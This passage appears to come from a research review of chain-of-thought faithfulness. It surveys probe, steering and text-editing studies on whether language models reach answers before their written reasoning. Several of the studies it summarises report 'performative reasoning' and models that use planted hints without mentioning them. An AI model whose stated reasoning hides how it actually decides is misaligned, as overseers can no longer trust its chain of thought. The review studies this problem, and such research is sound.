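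To test whether the direction affects the answer, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token the model generated, pushing correct answers towards the wrong one. For every model and task, this changed more answers than a push of the same size in an unrelated direction. Some of the resulting chains contained false facts that supported the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, an earlier post on Gemma 2 9B alone, examined 69 chains on sports and counted 31 with false supporting facts and 34 with true facts but a conclusion that did not follow.

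In the larger study, an AI judge reviewed a random sample of 200 chains with changed answers and found that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. The steering therefore seems to have damaged the reasoning in many cases as well as redirecting it. It also acted on the answer token itself, so Cox and colleagues accept that it may have biased the final choice directly. The experiment is good evidence that the direction can change the answer, but weaker evidence that an unsteered model relies on an answer it reached early.

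They also edited the chains. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a subtly wrong chain changed far more answers on the anachronisms task, between 52% and 78%. The probe could predict Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on that task perfectly before the chain, yet a wrong chain changed 78% of them.

When a model's early answer conflicts with its chain of thought, the model can follow the chain instead, so the arithmetic study's patching results do not rule out a tentative early answer.

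### Predicting success or failure

A model's hidden states can also indicate whether its reasoning will succeed, which is different from containing the answer. A student, for example, may recognise that a problem is too hard without knowing the solution.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict, from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whether each model would solve maths problems with a chain of thought. They balanced the data so guessing would be right half the time. Predictions made before the model wrote anything were 60% to 76.4% accurate, depending on the model and dataset. BERT, an older language model given only the text, reached 53.5% to 69.1%, so much of the signal was in the wording of the problem. Using the hidden states improved accuracy over BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

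The best result came from Llama on olympiad problems. Llama solved 50% of that balanced set with a chain of thought, but only about 18% without one. So for most of the problems it solved with one, it probably had no correct answer in advance, and the network was probably detecting something more like difficulty.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-3B's final answers to competition maths problems would be wrong. After the first step of the solution, the probe had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a simple classifier based on the words of that step. The paper's headline AUC of 0.95 is for complete chains from this model, and the other four models with held-out scores reached 0.72 to 0.85.

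When a model tried the same problem several times, its wrong attempts tended to get higher error scores than its right ones, so the signal reflects more than the problem's difficulty. The one reasoning model tested did not show this pattern.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Steering away from the error direction gained at most four percentage points, and choosing the attempt with the lowest error score did worse than a majority vote. Blending in hidden states from a correct solution reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero in one setting. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The failures show that these methods can't exploit the signal, but a patch that makes the output incoherent has broken the model's computation in general, so we can learn little from it about what the signal normally does.

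### Multiple-choice questions and larger models

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Both are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. The study used MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

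They estimated the final answer from each partial chain by applying a probe to the hidden states, by prompting the model to answer immediately (a "forced answer"), and by having a second language model read the text so far and report which option, if any, it indicated. If the first two methods find the answer well before the second model can, the first model has an answer that its text has not yet revealed. They call this performative reasoning.

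On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start of DeepSeek-R1's chains, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA, all three started low and improved together. The authors compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap in that model shrank on the harder questions but did not disappear.

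In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. In one of these chains, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term "New World Order" and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

The type of probe made a large difference. An ordinary linear probe, which uses one token's hidden state at a time, averaged 31.85% accuracy over DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, where guessing gives 25%. An attention probe, which takes a learned weighted combination of the hidden states of all tokens so far, averaged 87.98%.

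The arithmetic study's probes also read single tokens, so they might have missed early answers spread over several tokens. But the arithmetic study trained a separate probe for every position in a fixed layout, whereas Boppana and colleagues used one linear probe at any point in chains of varied wording. Cox and colleagues also succeeded by reading a single token at a fixed position, so single-token probes may be weak mainly when the same probe is used at different positions.

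Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads the answer instead of working it out. But a probe trained on random labels would score near chance on new items either way, as Hewitt and Liang noted. The forced answers are better evidence because they involve no probe.

### An answer or the next word

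A probe applied partway through a chain of thought may be decoding a word the model is about to write rather than its final answer. To separate the two possibilities, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, chose moments when a model was about to mention a wrong candidate but had not yet mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to decode the next candidate and another to decode the final answer from the same hidden states.

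| Model, on a synthetic reasoning task | Next candidate mentioned (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer could be read no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but with 85.7% accuracy one token before. In the arithmetic study, the sub-answers similarly become readable to the probes close to where the model writes them.

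The result did not hold on MMLU. Han and colleagues used an attention probe on Qwen3-8B and found that the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. The probe beat the baseline for the final answer by 40 percentage points before the chain had referred to any option by letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. A probe that solved the questions itself would be unlikely to reproduce the model's mistakes so often, so this is stronger evidence than the random-label control that the probe was decoding the model's answer.

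The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and probe. The authors tried to run a matched comparison, but some probes did not train properly, so they cannot say which change reversed the result. Their MMLU experiment still supports the finding of Boppana and colleagues that, on such questions, a model can have an answer early.

### Tests that use only the text

Other researchers leave the hidden states alone and interrupt or edit the chain. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured the model's confidence in its eventual answer $A_f$ after each step:

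$$c_i = P(A_f \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_i).$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_i$ are the steps written so far, and $c_0$ is the confidence before the first step. If $c_i$ stays high and flat, the chain probably did little to change the answer.

They compared eight models on five sets of questions, mainly commonsense and analytical ones where chain-of-thought reasoning helps little. Instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer in 25% of cases and reasoning models in 24%. Distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output, changed theirs in 65%. The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply only at the last step.

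The figure for distilled models may be too high. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers from small distilled models were less accurate than probes on the same chains, possibly because these models respond badly to interruption. A poor first answer caused by the interruption would then wrongly count as a change of mind. More generally, *Schrödinger's CoT*, by Kang, Musker and colleagues, argues that measuring a chain's causal effect changes that effect.

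Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted hints in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected cases where the hint changed the answer. In some distilled models, a chain that never mentioned the hint still raised the model's confidence in the hinted answer step by step. In reasoning models, confidence was often high from the start, even when the chain acknowledged the hint. Whether a chain mentions the hint is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the chain influenced the answer. Cox and colleagues report that in separate hint tests by Chen and colleagues in 2025, models reported using the hint in fewer than 20% of samples.

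Zhao, Sun and colleagues scored individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step $s$ to get $s'$, and measured how far this moved the model's confidence $p$ in its answer. They did this once with the earlier steps $C$ intact and once with those steps also corrupted ($C'$), then averaged the two:

$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p(C,s)-p(C,s')| + |p(C',s)-p(C',s')|\big).$$

The second term identifies steps that could support the answer alone but look unimportant when earlier steps also support it. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, only 6.4% of Qwen-2.5's steps scored above 0.3, and the mean score was about 0.03. Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps decorative and conclude that harder problems do not necessarily produce more faithful reasoning.

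The low scores may also result from the test's timing, because the model has to answer immediately after the step in question. Early in a long solution the model may be unable to answer, so changing a number there would barely move its confidence, even if later steps depend on that number. This would fit the finding that later steps score higher on average. Low scores are more convincing for steps that re-check a finished result, and about 12% of Qwen-2.5's checking steps scored below 0.005.

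These tests measure different dependences among the problem, the chain and the answer:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reading the answer before the chain (Cox and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues) | Whether the problem alone gives the model an answer, but not whether the model uses it |
| Steering during the chain (Cox and colleagues) | The effect of an answer-related direction, both directly on the answer and through the chain |
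| Removing the chain (Cox and colleagues) | Whether the answer can depend directly on the problem |
| Substituting a wrong chain, or changing one step (Cox and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) | How the answer depends on the chain |
| Tracking confidence along the chain (Lewis-Lim and colleagues) | The direct effect of the problem at the start, then the added effect of the chain |
| Planting a hint (Lewis-Lim and colleagues) | How the answer depends on the prompt, and whether the chain reports it |
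| Predicting success or failure (Afzal and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues) | None of the three |

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A natural explanation for the different results is that models reach their answers early when a task needs no written steps. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA supports this, as do differences between models of different sizes. On the same MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in its smaller distilled versions, for which the questions are presumably harder. In the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracy of these readings started near chance.

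Cox and colleagues also report that their probes do worse on tasks where the chain helps more. Averaging their figures over the five models gives a less tidy result:

| Task | Accuracy gained from the chain | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Social actions | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

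The chain helped about equally on sports and logical deduction, but early answers were much easier to read on sports. Within logical deduction, the pattern was the opposite of what would be expected. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from the chain (24 points) and had the most readable early answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least readable ones.

The arithmetic study's results are harder to explain this way. Qwen2.5-7B can solve most Level 3 problems without written steps, so that ability is evidently not enough to make the answer appear early.

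When a model reaches its answer may depend more on the kind of work a task requires than on the amount. To judge a sentence about sport, a model mostly has to recall which sport a player and an action belong to, and it may do so while reading. To order objects or solve linked equations, it has to combine intermediate results. This distinction would also fit the difference between MMLU and GPQA, but none of these studies varies recall and calculation separately while holding difficulty constant.

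How much a model needs a chain must still limit how often it has the answer early, because a model that almost never answers correctly without a chain cannot have a usable correct answer in advance. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared accuracy with and without a chain on 25 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79% with a chain and 74% without one on sports questions, but 66% with a chain and almost zero without one on multistep arithmetic. They could raise accuracy without a full chain by rotating one hidden state before the model answered. But they built each rotation from the question's own chain and used the correct answer to select the states, so this doesn't show that the model had the answer early.

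Newer models can complete longer tasks without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete half the time without writing any reasoning. That length doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. This is slower than an earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research explains the difference by saying that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The benchmarks include some factual recall, so the trend doesn't measure calculation alone.

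Newer models can therefore do more without a chain of thought, but the range of tasks they can do only with one has grown faster. A current model might solve all five levels of the arithmetic study's equations without writing out any steps, so a fair repeat would need longer problems as well as the original ones.
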